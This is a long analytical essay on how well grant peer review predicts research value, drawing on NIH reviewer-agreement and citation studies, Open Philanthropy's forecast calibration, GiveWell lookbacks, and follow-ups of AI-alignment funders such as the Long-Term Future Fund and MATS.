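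But all 25 applications had won NIH funding, either at the first attempt or after revision. Choosing only strong applications lowers an ICC even if the reviewers are just as accurate, an effect called *range restriction*. Suppose two reviewers score eight proposals on a 10-point scale. They give the four strong ones 9 and 9, 9 and 8, 8 and 9, and 8 and 8. They give the four weak ones 3 and 3, 3 and 2, 2 and 3, and 2 and 2. The correlation between the two reviewers is 0.97 across all eight proposals. It is zero among the four strong ones, although the reviewers never differ by more than a point.

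Erosheva and colleagues looked for this effect in 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, whose scores had an ICC of 0.34 for one reviewer. The ICC fell when they kept only the applications with the best average scores, and it reached zero once they kept fewer than 69% of the full set. The result was nearly the same for the 72 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Erosheva and colleagues also pointed out that with only two or three scores per application, the usual estimation method can return exactly zero even if the true ICC is higher.

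But their test probably exaggerates the effect, because they chose the top applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. This narrows the spread of average scores, including the part due to error, while reviewers of the same application still disagree about as much as before. In Pier's experiment, one group of reviewers had chosen the applications and another scored them for the study. Suppose the original reviewers' average score had a reliability of 0.61, they funded the top 18%, and values are normally distributed. An ICC of 0.34 would then fall to about 0.21 among the funded applications, still above Pier's interval. If the original reviewers had made no errors, it would fall to about 0.10. Range restriction therefore seems to explain much of Pier's result, but perhaps not all of it.

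In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, half of which had not been funded. Agreement was still low. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.2, compared with 0.61 in the NIH's own records. The difference may be because scientists read less carefully when no money depends on their scores.

Range restriction is a good reason not to conclude from Pier's finding of zero agreement that peer review is arbitrary. But low agreement is still a problem for a fund that has to choose among strong proposals. The Alignment Project's expert reviewers saw only the 101 applications that staff had kept from more than 800, and they probably agreed less about those than they would have about the full set.

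Gallo and colleagues reported a large difference of this kind. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding about four times in five when it had a poor score, but only about one time in three when it had a top score. (Marie Curie reviewers did the opposite and disagreed more about weak proposals, perhaps because a score near 100 leaves little room for dispute.)

This disagreement costs little if the strong proposals are nearly equal in value, but a lot if value has a heavy tail.

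### How many acceptances are wrong

Bartoš and Martinková estimated that about 40% of funded NIH proposals did not belong among the best. The estimate requires only an intraclass correlation (ICC), the number of reviewers and the selection rate.

With a single-reviewer ICC of 0.34, the average score from 2.8 reviewers has a reliability of 0.59, and so a correlation of 0.77 with the reviewers' common view. If both follow bell curves, 60% of the proposals in the top 18% by average score are also in the top 18% by the common view. The other 40% are wrong acceptances.

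Bartoš and Martinková did the same for several other funders and got results from about 18% to 75%. The last column of the next table gives the share of wrong acceptances if each funder had instead chosen among all its applicants by lottery.

| Case | ICC, one reviewer | Reviewers | Selection rate | Wrong acceptances | With a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, highest ICC | 0.37 | about 4 | 51% | 18% | 49% |
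| NIH, 2014–16 | 0.34 | 2.8 | 18% | 40% | 82% |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences, 2009–11, lowest ICC | 0.14 | 2 | 5% | 75% | 95% |

Most of the difference between 18% and 75% comes from the selection rate. A funder that accepts half its applicants will pick many of the right ones even if its scoring is poor, while one that accepts 5% has to find a few proposals among many. At any given selection rate, the funders that Bartoš and Martinková examined differed by at most 30 percentage points.

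Adding reviewers reduces mistakes only slowly. With 10 reviewers per proposal instead of 2.8, the NIH's rate of mistakes would still be about 24%. All these rates are minimums, since they leave out errors that reviewers share.

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 30% of applications. If three managers had scored each application and agreed only as well as reviewers at the Research Council of Norway, about 37% of the grants would have been wrong acceptances, compared with 70% in a lottery. At that error rate, a fund that made 20 grants would make seven or eight wrong ones on average, though in a single year the number could be three or twelve by chance.

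### Agreement among alignment funders

These figures for the Long-Term Future Fund use an ICC from Norway because no alignment funder seems to have published one of its own. There also seems to be no published measurement of agreement among the outside experts who review alignment proposals. The only direct evidence is comments by a few fund managers in online discussions.

A manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister of the Long-Term Future Fund that supports projects to build the effective altruism community, wrote that large disagreements were "not uncommon" within the fund's committee. The manager expected the two funds' managers to disagree at least as much about each other's grants. The manager explained that such decisions depend on judgement calls, which people make differently even when they share basic views, and that it may be unclear whether a grant meant to improve the long-term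 future would do good or harm. The manager still thought that both funds generally decided well, and compared the difficulty to that of hiring or predicting which start-ups will succeed.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had the impression that colleagues there agreed about the top grants much more often than they disagreed, and usually agreed about the others too. The manager thought this was partly because they were right, and partly because the fund tended to choose people with similar judgement. If similar judgement is the main reason, their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since people who think alike tend to make the same mistakes.

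The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Suppose two managers work independently, each would fund 30% of applications, and the ICC for one manager is only 0.3. They would still reach the same verdict on about 66% of applications, so either could truthfully say that they usually agree. But two people who each picked 30% at random would agree on 58%, and the second manager would fund only 43% of the applications that the first wanted to fund.

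Hopeless applications also raise the rate of agreement. The manager at the Long-Term Future Fund would not have been surprised if the fund rejected more than half of its applications at first look because they had no plausible way of improving the long-term future. Any two sensible people would agree about most of those. On applications near the funding bar, they might agree no better than Pier's reviewers did.

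It is hard to tell whether reviewers agree more or less in alignment than in science at large. Open calls attract applications of widely varying quality, and grantmakers often come from the same small community, both of which should raise the ICC. Alignment researchers also disagree about which dangers matter and have no accepted measure of success, which should lower it. Until someone measures it, a reasonable guess for a full set of applications is an ICC of 0.2 to 0.4, the typical range for single reviewers at science funders. It would probably be lower for a shortlist.

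A fund could measure fairly cheaply how far its grantmakers agree. One commenter suggested picking some of the highest-impact grants at random and having several grantmakers evaluate them without talking to one another. That sample would cover too narrow a range of quality, so the fund should include rejected applications as well. The scores would also have to be independent. The Long-Term Future Fund's old scores may not be, if managers read the lead investigator's opinion before adding their own.

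A fund that measured how far its managers agree would get only a rough estimate. With 72 applications and three reviewers for each, Erosheva and colleagues got a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.52 for the intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single reviewer. With that much precision, a fund could learn whether its managers agree much less than science reviewers do, but it couldn't detect a modest improvement from one year to the next.

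## How well review scores predict research results

Reliability limits how high r, the correlation between scores and true value, can be. Estimating r requires comparing scores with results. Almost everyone who has tried this had results only for funded projects and measured achievement by counting papers, citations or patents.

Most of the data come from the NIH's standard research grant, the R01. The NIH converts a panel's average score for an application into a percentile. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 10th percentile did better than about 90% of those the panel saw. Each institute within the NIH mostly funds applications in order of percentile until its money runs out.

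### One set of grants, two conclusions

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest study so far, covering 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers from each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents. Among grants that the same panel scored in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 20% fewer citations and 9% fewer papers.

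Reviewers could produce this pattern by favouring well-known applicants, without reading the proposals. So Li and Agha adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers and citations, and the gap in citations shrank from 20% to 15%. Further adjustments for experience, previous grants and institution hardly changed it. About three quarters of the relationship was not explained by the applicant's CV. After all the adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse was also associated with 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year.

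Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything weaker. Scores explained less than 1% of the variance in citations among these grants, a correlation of about 0.09. A randomly chosen highly cited grant had a better score than a randomly chosen less-cited one 54% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.54), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, percentile zero, 17% produced no citations.

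The two results are compatible. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, a score one percentile point better went with 9.6 more citations on average. If the NIH could have afforded only half of these grants, picking the half with better scores instead of choosing at random would have gained it about 48 citations per grant, or roughly 16% of the 291 that the average grant received in Li and Agha's full sample. The correlation is low because citations vary widely among grants with the same score, with a standard deviation of about 600. This makes scores nearly useless for predicting how a single grant will turn out, but a funder that makes thousands of grants can still benefit from them.

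Part of the 9.6 citations may be an artefact. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the funding bar rose, so newer grants had both better scores and more citations. But this can't explain Li and Agha's result, since they compared grants from the same year.

A bigger concern for funders is that scores seem to carry much less information about marginal proposals, where funders need it most, than about the top proposals, which they would accept anyway. Li and Agha found that grants near percentile zero, the best score, produced 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, as many as the average grant produced in total. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004 papers. Fang and colleagues likewise found a clear advantage only for grants at percentile 2 or better.

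### Smaller studies

Researchers at the NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute found even weaker relationships. In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), Lauer, Danthi and Kaltman tested whether percentiles could identify which of 6,873 grants from a thirty-year period went on to produce a paper in the most-cited tenth. The area under the curve was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. An earlier study of the same institute by Danthi and colleagues (2014), cited in Wang's *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), found no consistent relation between percentiles and any measure of citations among 1,492 cardiovascular grants.

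Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, found a more encouraging result at another biomedical funder, which received 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006 and funded 227. They described the correlation between scores and citations as moderate, with an R² of 0.44, but they calculated this by grouping grants with identical scores and correlating the 21 group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual grants. The difference in citations between individual grants above and below the median score was statistically significant, but it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.18.

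Before running these tests, Gallo and colleagues removed one grant with an exceptional number of citations, in case it created a false trend. Reviewers had given that grant a score of 1.3, on a scale where 1 is best and the median funded grant had 1.8. Removing an outlier makes sense when estimating a typical relationship, but 30% of this funder's grants produced 89% of its citations. When value is this concentrated, a funder most wants to know whether its reviewers can spot the outliers.

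### The missing rejections

*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) reviewed 105 papers and concluded that peer review is at best a weak predictor of research performance. Much of its evidence comes from studies of funded grants, including some of those above. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) argues that such studies can't test whether review works, because they leave out the proposals that reviewers rejected.

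Range restriction, which can hide agreement between reviewers, can also hide a link between scores and results. In one example, a test for would-be pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with completing flight training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of candidates with the best scores.

Funded NIH grants come from a similarly narrow band of review scores. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17.4%. About 97% of the funded applications scored at the 30th percentile or better.

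The few grants with weaker scores were also unusual because staff had picked them by hand. At percentiles between 35 and 40, the NIH funded fewer than one application in 32. Staff also negotiated changes before making an award, and generally cut the budget and duration more when the score was worse. They could drop a flawed experiment or fix a weak design, but the score stayed the same. If the hand-picked projects did well, the scores would look less accurate than they were. Li and Agha's data fit this explanation, since the 1% of grants that the NIH funded despite percentiles above 50 did better than their scores suggested.

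Lindner and Nakamura worked at the Center for Scientific Review, the NIH office that runs most of the agency's peer review, so they had a stake in the question. Their statistical point is still sound, but it shows only that review could work without these studies detecting it.

If scores follow a bell curve and the funder accepts proposals strictly from the top, a standard correction gives the correlation for all applicants:

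r = u × r_f / √(1 − r_f² + u² × r_f²)

Here r_f is the correlation among funded proposals, and u is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of funded applicants' scores. When a funder accepts the top 20%, u is about 2.1, so the correlation of 0.09 from Fang and colleagues becomes 0.19 after correction.

The table applies this correction to four of the studies. It assumes that the funders accepted the top 30% in Li and Agha's study, the top 20% in the next two and the top 11% in the last. (Li and Agha reported percentages. These convert to a correlation of about 0.16 with the logarithm of citations, if citations have the kind of heavy tail described earlier.)

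| Study | Funded grants | Outcome | r among funded grants | Estimated r for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Agha | 137,215 | Citations | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Fang and colleagues | 102,740 | Citations | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Lauer and colleagues | 6,873 | A paper in the most-cited tenth | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Gallo and colleagues | 227 | Citations, adjusted for time | 0.18 | 0.39 |

These figures are rough because the correction assumes that scores and results are related in the same way below the funding bar as above it, and nobody has observed the results below it. Li and Agha's curve was already flattening towards the bar, which suggests that the corrected figures may be too high. But many rejected proposals have serious flaws that reviewers can easily see, and a correlation calculated from good proposals doesn't measure how well reviewers catch those flaws, so the figures could also be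 too low.

### What happened below the bar in 2009

In 2009 the US Congress gave the NIH an extra $10.4 billion as part of an economic stimulus package. The NIH spent some of it on applications that had scored well but missed the funding cutoff. The results of those projects show what funders normally lose by rejecting similar applications.

The heart institute (NHLBI) planned to use the money for applications from the 15.1 to the 25.0 percentile. Danthi and colleagues (2015) later compared 165 grants that had missed the usual cutoff with 458 that had met it. Wang reports that they found no clear difference in citation impact per million dollars, after adjusting for field and year.

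This result suggests that the institute lost little by rejecting such proposals in ordinary years, or that it gained little by ranking them below the others. Even the lower group was in the top quarter of all applications, so the result doesn't show that scores are worthless. The lower group's grants were also smaller, with a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million, and ran for three years instead of about five. If the first million dollars of a project typically achieves more than the second, a comparison per dollar favours the smaller grants.

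The sample was also too small to rule out a meaningful difference. Suppose r is 0.2 for all applicants and citations have the same spread as in Li and Agha's data. Projects between the 15th and 25th percentiles should then earn about 17% fewer citations than projects with better scores. A study with 165 grants in one group and 458 in the other would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

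Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, made the same comparison across the whole NIH, with 2,790 projects from below the bar and 9,866 regular ones. They judged each project by its most-cited paper. Projects from below the bar received 13.8% fewer citations per dollar and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5%. They were no more likely to produce nothing.

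Stimulus projects tended to start later, so their papers had less time to attract citations. But when Park and colleagues looked only at projects that started in the same five months of 2009, the gap was still 14% to 19%. An r of 0.15 to 0.2 would produce a gap of about that size if the bands on either side of the funding cutoff were similar to the heart institute's.

The difference almost disappeared when they adjusted for traits such as team size, recent grants and the institution's record. They suggest that the NIH may use such traits as clues to quality, in which case the reviewers' own insight would explain less than Li and Agha found. But they measured team size by counting the people named on each project's papers. Successful projects tend to produce more papers and therefore name more people, so this adjustment may have removed some of the difference they wanted to measure.

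### Winners and near-losers

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of winning and rejected applicants in the biological and social sciences. The best rejected applicants, equal in number to the winners, had higher citation impact than the winners.

How much this result counts against the reviewers depends on how the best rejected applicants were chosen. If they were chosen by citations, they will usually beat the winners even when the reviewers are good. Suppose a fund accepts 20 of 100 applicants and the correlation between review scores and research results is 0.5. The winners' results will average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. The top 20 of the 80 rejected applicants, picked with hindsight, will average about 1.0 above it. A fair test would pick the rejected applicants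 by their review scores.

If funded applicants do better than rejected ones, the grant itself may be the reason. Li and Agha left out rejected applications because of this. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff doesn't help, because their scores are almost the same. That comparison mostly measures how a grant affects a researcher's career, and is weak evidence of whether the reviewers chose well.

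*External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) covers 48 studies that compared review decisions with research results. Of the studies that included unfunded applicants, 91% found at least some predictive validity, compared with 71% of those that didn't. Range restriction would produce a difference in this direction, because funded applicants' scores vary less than those of the whole pool. But so would the grants themselves, if they helped funded applicants get better results. In a large enough sample, even a correlation of 0.05 would count as "at least some" validity.

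Part of the problem doesn't apply to papers, because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Wang found that among 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference, those with higher average scores attracted more citations than a random draw. This is evidence that scores can be informative even among rejected papers, though a finished paper is much easier to judge than a research plan.

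### What citations leave out

These estimates mostly measure how well review scores predict citations, but a funder wants valuable research. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite a paper because it helps them persuade readers, whether or not it is sound. Striking positive results therefore attract more citations than equally relevant null results, and some findings with over a thousand citations have failed to hold up. If citations are a bad measure of value, neither the low correlations nor Li and Agha's higher ones show how well reviewers identify valuable research.

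If citations have a correlation of 0.6 with the value of research, and the rest of the variation in citations is noise unrelated to reviewers' scores, then an observed correlation of 0.2 between scores and citations implies a correlation of about 0.33 between scores and value. But the noise may be related to the scores, because reviewers and the researchers who later cite the work belong to the same field and may favor the same fashionable topics and famous laboratories. Scores could then predict citations fairly well while predicting value badly.

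Li and Agha's adjustments for past citations and institution partly account for fame, but not for fashion. Their result for patents also helps, because companies hold most of the patents that cite NIH-funded papers and have less reason to follow academic taste. Guthrie and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers' opinions only weakly predicted the commercial success of early-stage technologies in small businesses. So the relationship doesn't seem to be limited to citations, but it isn't strong on other measures either.

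### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

One error that reviewers might share is a dislike of unusual proposals. Guthrie and colleagues describe bias against innovative research as the best-supported finding about how well review works. But in their summary table they rate the evidence for it as only suggestive, meaning there is too little for a clear conclusion. They give a higher rating to the evidence that review predicts performance only weakly.

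Some individual findings are still worrying. In work that Guthrie and colleagues cite, reviewers gave novel proposals lower scores even after adjustment for quality, and doubts about feasibility didn't explain the difference. Schweiger and colleagues report a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of risky research, mainly in the first round, when panels saw only a CV and a short description. According to Wang, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found that NIH reviewers appear to penalise scientists who change direction when they apply to renew a grant.

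Li and Agha thought their results were evidence against this criticism, because scores predicted the most-cited papers better than they predicted citations in general. Park and colleagues also found that regular NIH projects varied more in impact than projects that had scored below the usual funding cutoff, which they took as a sign that the NIH doesn't avoid risk. But both studies cover only proposals that did well in review. A panel could rank promising conventional proposals well but score unconventional ones too low to be funded, and neither data set would show it.

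A highly cited paper isn't necessarily novel. Li and Agha counted only papers from the first five years of a grant, so an idea that took ten years to work out would look like a failure.

### A range for r

For a full set of applications to an established science funder, 0.1 to 0.5 is a defensible range for r, and 0.3 is a reasonable working figure. The estimates in the table run from 0.09 to 0.39, and the 2009 comparison across the NIH suggests 0.15 to 0.2. The range extends above these figures because noise in citations makes reviewers look less accurate than they are. Going much higher would require new evidence, because shared tastes could already be inflating the estimates.

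Hesselberg and colleagues note that literature reviews often attribute the weak correlations between scores and results to low agreement between reviewers. But if average scores already have a reliability of 0.5, adding similar reviewers could raise a correlation of 0.3 to at most about 0.42. Part of the remaining prediction error comes from events that nobody could have foreseen from a proposal.

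For alignment funders, the lower half of the range, 0.1 to 0.3, seems more likely. About a quarter of the relationship Li and Agha found came from applicants' publication records, and many people who apply to alignment funds are students or recent graduates with few papers. NIH reviewers can also use decades of results in their fields to judge what a good experiment looks like, while alignment reviewers have far fewer results to learn from.

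There are also reasons to expect better results. Open calls attract hopeless applications, which should raise r across all applications, just as they raise agreement between reviewers. Grantmakers at a small fund can also question applicants and ask for changes, which NIH reviewers can't do. These advantages help least with the proposals a fund finds hardest to decide on. If r is 0.3 across all applications, it is only about 0.13 among the top-scoring eighth.

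No funder has yet run the test that would settle how well review scores predict research results. Lindner and Nakamura say it would have to include projects funded at random from the whole range of scores. That would mean paying for some proposals that every reviewer thought were bad. Few funders would accept this, and an alignment funder should refuse to fund such a proposal if the work might be dangerous.

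## What alignment funders' forecasts and follow-ups show

No alignment funder seems to have published a comparison of its scores with what its grants achieved. The largest related data set comes from Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Open Philanthropy's staff could attach forecasts to any grant they recommended, such as a 70% chance that a charity would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. When a forecast fell due, the person who made it usually marked it true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, audited the results. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had fallen due. Of these, they had marked 743 true or false and left 115 unjudged, for example because the wording was too vague. They hadn't yet dealt with the other 487.

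Prieto used the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose ten grantees each have a milestone, and five of them will reach it. Ann gives each grantee a 50% chance and scores 0.25. Ben gives 80% to five grantees, four of whom succeed, and 20% to the other five, one of whom succeeds. Ben scores 0.16. Cat gives the same two groups 100% and 0%, and scores 0.20.

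Ann and Ben have perfect *calibration*, because events happen as often as they predict. Cat is overconfident. But Ann can't tell the grantees apart, and so has no *resolution*. To calculate resolution, take the success rate in each group of forecasts, subtract the overall success rate, square the difference and average over all the forecasts. This gives 0.09 for both Ben and Cat, and zero for Ann. If b is the share of events that happen,

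Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b × (1 − b)

For Cat, this is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20. A fund that wanted to back the five most promising grantees would do equally well with Ben's or Cat's advice.

Open Philanthropy's mean Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. In the workshop slides *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto split the score into 0.004 for miscalibration, minus 0.037 for resolution, plus 0.250 for b × (1 − b), where b is the share of predicted events that happened. So the staff were well calibrated, but their forecasts had low resolution, meaning they did little to separate events that happened from events that didn't.

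| Forecast | Number marked | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80% | 49 | 80% |

Staff made eight of these forecasts with more than 90% confidence, and only five came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each event had a 95% chance, the probability of three or more misses would have been less than 1%. In reply to a reader who suspected wider overconfidence, Prieto fitted a line to the whole calibration curve and found a slope between 0.77 and 0.996, where 1 would be perfect.

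The outcomes have a variance of b × (1 − b), or about 0.25, so a resolution of 0.037 means the forecasts explain about 15% of it. The square root of that share gives a correlation of roughly 0.38. (Correlating the forecasts with the outcomes directly, using the midpoint of each ten-point range, gives 0.37.) This correlation is higher than most estimates for science funders, and above the 0.1 to 0.3 that seems likely for alignment.

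### Why 0.38 is not the validity of alignment grants

The main problem is that the forecasts can separate likely events from unlikely ones without helping a funder tell which grants are better. Each write-up that included forecasts had three to eight of them. Suppose a grantmaker gives each of two grantees a 90% chance of hiring an assistant and a 10% chance of changing national policy. If both hire an assistant and neither changes policy, the forecasts have perfect resolution but contain no information about which grant was better.

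Most of the events were also milestones, and reaching a milestone may have little to do with a project's value. An alignment project can publish its paper on time and still turn out to be useless. Prieto's slides include a similar point, that the probability of an event is unrelated to its importance.

The forecasts covered everything Open Philanthropy funded, including vaccine research and campaigns for cage-free eggs, and Prieto gave no separate figure for AI. In about a quarter of the programme areas, staff scored no better than 0.25.

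The forecasters also chose their own questions and scored their own answers, so they may have picked easy questions or scored their answers generously. They could decide some of the outcomes, such as whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Only 2% of the forecasts were about something going wrong.

Other features of the data could make 0.38 too low. Nearly all the forecasts concerned grants that Open Philanthropy had funded, so range restriction applies. Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Luke Muehlhauser thought better resolution would take far more work. Marking milestones true or false also leaves out how well a grantee did. If each milestone meant passing the midpoint of a bell-shaped measure of progress, the forecasts would correlate with progress itself at about 0.48.

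Nobody knows how these biases balance out, so a fund shouldn't use 0.38 as its r. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make such forecasts, but it doesn't seem to have published an audit since 2022. In his slides, Prieto reported no sign that accuracy was improving.

### When results can be converted into value

GiveWell, which directs donations to global health charities, has done a smaller review of the same kind. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 forecasts with known results out of 660 that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Events they thought unlikely happened a little more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened a little less often. GiveWell didn't publish a resolution figure, so there is no correlation to compare with Open Philanthropy's. It found that its researchers and grantees were often too optimistic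 about timelines.

GiveWell has since estimated the value of some past grants, and *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes the first two estimates. GiveWell now estimates that a $17 million grant for cash incentives to vaccinate children in Nigeria averted about 7,900 deaths, compared with the 4,300 it had expected. It estimates that the part of a vitamin A grant spent in the first two years will avert about 450 deaths, compared with an expected 2,200. These estimates still come from a model, though with better data, and GiveWell had to correct an error in the first version.

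Before making the grants, GiveWell rated the vitamin programme at about 24 times its benchmark for cost-effectiveness and the vaccination programme at about 11 times. Afterwards it rated the vitamin programme at 2 to 11 times, depending on the state, and the vaccination programme at about 25 times, reversing their order. This is only one pair, and GiveWell chose large or informative grants to review, so the reversal doesn't show that its rankings are generally poor.

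The vitamin estimate fell mainly because fewer children were deficient than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received supplements anyway. Imperfect surveys showed high coverage, so a forecast that the charity would reach most children could have come true even though the grant achieved a fifth of what GiveWell expected.

Grantees' own data can mislead a funder too. In 2022 GiveWell gave about $65 million for chlorine dispensers to make water safer. According to *Looking Back to Give Better*, GiveWell's recap of a June 2026 webinar, about a third as many people were using the dispensers as GiveWell had estimated. The charity's routine monitoring had suggested much higher use, and a separate study in Kenya revealed the problem.

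Alignment funders can copy the independent checks. But they have no measure equivalent to deaths averted, so they can't yet tell whether a grant was worth twice as much as they expected or a fifth as much.

### A follow-up of 23 alignment-era grants

In 2021 Sempere, an independent researcher, checked what had become of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019 (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*). Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two forums, then judged whether the project had done what the fund hoped or something equally valuable. Sempere worked mostly alone and left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

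| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, and six lacked enough information to judge. The success rate was therefore between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if all six succeeded. Sempere at first took a lack of search results as a sign of failure, but some of the grantees he found little about had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

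One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that the grant's value depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way, which remained unknown.

Grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed seemed to do considerably better. That is plausible, and it would give funders a signal that is easy to check. But Sempere gave no figures for it, and experienced people tend to have a larger public presence, which makes their successes easier to find.

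Sempere found the success rate a bit disappointing, though perhaps right for a fund that takes risks, while one reader of the follow-up thought it was high enough to suggest that the fund wasn't taking enough risks. The counts can't settle this because they don't measure how much value each grant produced. If one of the 23 grants produced nearly all the value, the fund's success would depend on that grant, and the table wouldn't show it.

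A success rate also can't show whether the managers chose well, because it leaves out the applicants they rejected. Suppose a fund accepts 30 of 100 applications and 65% of the accepted projects succeed. If 65% of the rejected projects would also have succeeded, the fund chose no better than a lottery, but if only 20% would have, the correlation between its decisions and success is 0.44. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of the applicants an alignment fund turned down.

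Fellowships can learn only a limited amount about their own effect from their success rates. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of participants in an extension of the MATS training programme had published something, and 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but some of them would have done so without the programme.

### Research plans at MATS

The closest thing to a validity study in alignment is an unsigned series of short analyses from May 2026, apparently written for internal use at MATS. MATS fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. This is much like scoring a grant proposal, except that the fellows have already been admitted.

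MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) compares SRP/FRP scores with two outcomes in three cohorts of 72 to 100 fellows each. The scores' correlations with whether a fellow later published were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04, and their correlations with mentors' ratings of the fellows were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. Pooling the cohorts gives a correlation with publication of about 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.15.

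These results are discouraging, but the scores could still be useful. The most recent cohort had only about six months to publish, and 12 of its 87 fellows had done so. Range restriction also lowers the correlation. If it were 0.3 across all applicants, we would expect 0.13 among the top eighth, which is just inside the interval.

Applications were somewhat better at predicting mentors' ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) used test results, education, experience and, for two of the three cohorts, reviewers' scores. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in each cohort's ratings. But each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, and the analysts tested each model on the same people they had used to build it. With 57 people, even five random numbers per person would explain about 9% of the variance.

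MATS also used an automated coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) reports that applicants with higher scores were more likely to be admitted, but that among those admitted, scores correlated with mentors' ratings at −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The paper presents this as strong evidence for dropping the test.

Range restriction makes this evidence weaker than it looks, especially since anyone admitted with a low coding score probably had other strengths that compensated. Suppose a programme admits the top 10% of applicants on the sum of a coding test score and an uncorrelated interview score, each of which has a correlation of 0.3 with performance among applicants. Among the people admitted, the coding test's correlation drops to about 0.07. The MATS correlations are even lower on average, so the test may well be poor.

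McCurdy and Woodside ran into the same difficulty with a Yale student fellowship that taught effective altruism rather than alignment research. They found no correlation between application scores and how engaged fellows later became, and tentatively advised groups with enough capacity to be less selective. A commenter on *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* objected that McCurdy and Woodside also needed to know about the applicants they had rejected.

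### Records a fund would need

To learn its own r, a fund would first have to keep the score each evaluator gave every application, including the rejected ones, before seeing the other evaluators' opinions. It should also ask the same question about every application, such as how likely independent experts are, three years later, to place the work in the top tenth of projects proposed that year. Differences between the answers would then reflect differences between projects, which most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts couldn't guarantee.

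The fund would need to record any changes it negotiated before paying and any money the applicant got elsewhere, since both can affect the results.

A fund should check grant results on a fixed date. Open Philanthropy usually waited until a renewal came up to score its forecasts about renewable grants, and a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund expected to review past grants mainly when grantees applied again. People whose projects failed may never apply again, so a fund that waits for new applications will see too large a share of successes.

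At least two people who haven't seen the original scores should judge each result separately. The fund could then estimate how reliable these judgments are and correct for the noise. Asking one person for more ratings helps less. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026), a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' ratings on four separate qualities. If a few projects are worth far more than the rest, a rough scale of 1, 10 and 100 would suit the results better than a scale of 1 to 5.

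The hardest part of follow-up is learning what happened to rejected applicants. A fund could contact a random sample of them and ask whether they did the project anyway, who funded it and what resulted. Because money itself affects results, comparing them with grantees would still be biased unless the fund awarded some grants at random.

All this takes time that grantmakers say they don't have. Prieto also warns in the slides that outside judges would need confidential information and might annoy grantees, and that staff might choose forecasts to improve their scores. A fund could save time by following up only a random sample of its applications.

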